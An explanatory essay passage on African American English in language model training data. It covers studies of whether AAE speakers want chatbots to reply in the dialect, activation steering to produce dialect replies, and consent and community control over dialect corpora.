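Many AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to write in AAE, which calls into question the assumption behind these corrections that more AAE in training data is desirable. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) used three language models to rewrite chatbot replies in light, medium or heavy AAE, then had AAE speakers rate the conversations. The speakers often rated the written AAE versions lower than the mainstream English one. In speech, however, they favoured a chatbot with an African American voice and subtle AAE features.

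The low ratings may partly reflect poorly written AAE. The heaviest versions averaged more than three respellings per turn meant to suggest pronunciation. The raters also judged fixed conversations written by a language model and did not talk to the chatbots themselves.

A larger experiment found a similar preference when participants did a task themselves. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, showed 498 AAE speakers two short videos and asked them difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant suggested answers in AAE for one video and in mainstream English for the other. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants accepted more suggestions from the mainstream version, trusted it more, and found it more satisfying and less frustrating.

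Both studies tested how an assistant should write, not whether it should understand AAE. A speaker may want a medical chatbot to understand *She be dizzy* as describing repeated dizziness and still prefer a reply in mainstream English. Deas and colleagues draw the same distinction and recommend that developers in areas such as medicine and law make sure that representative AAE remains in the training data.

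If a model learns AAE but replies in mainstream English, its m is close to zero by design. The next model then can't learn AAE from that output and has to learn it from human text. A protected store of human text and separate cutoffs for human pages fit these preferences better than a quota filled with generated AAE.

Some users will still want replies in AAE. Developers can provide them without retraining by adjusting a model's internal activations, as in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. In that paper, the adjustment improved the dialect match about twice as much as the best of the three alternatives, which were prompting, a change to decoding and additional training. The method works only if the model has already learned the dialect, so the training data still needs to include AAE.

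### Consent and community control

Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAE without the consent and involvement of AAE-speaking communities could increase privacy risks and spread misleading ideas of the dialect. Heavy weighting would add to the privacy risk, because a model is more likely to reproduce a personal post that is repeated 30 times in training. Someone who agreed to an interview with a linguist may not have expected a company to train a commercial chatbot on it.

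Zaghouani recommends that dialect communities help decide what a collection contains, who may use it and how to review harm. Builders can restrict access to sensitive material, let people opt out, and share benefits with contributors. The recommendations draw on the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics).

It is less clear who could exercise that authority for AAE, which has over 30 million speakers, as estimated in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. Zaghouani acknowledges that representatives of a dispersed population are hard to identify. An advisory board could set rules for a particular archive but couldn't consent for everyone whose posts appear in a web crawl.

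Requiring consent would make a protected store smaller, at least at first, because its builders could no longer take every page they found. But it would let them ask contributors whether they speak AAE and whether they wrote the text themselves, which no classifier can establish reliably. If a contributor later withdrew, the builders could leave that person's text out of the next corpus, though synthetic text derived from it might already be circulating.
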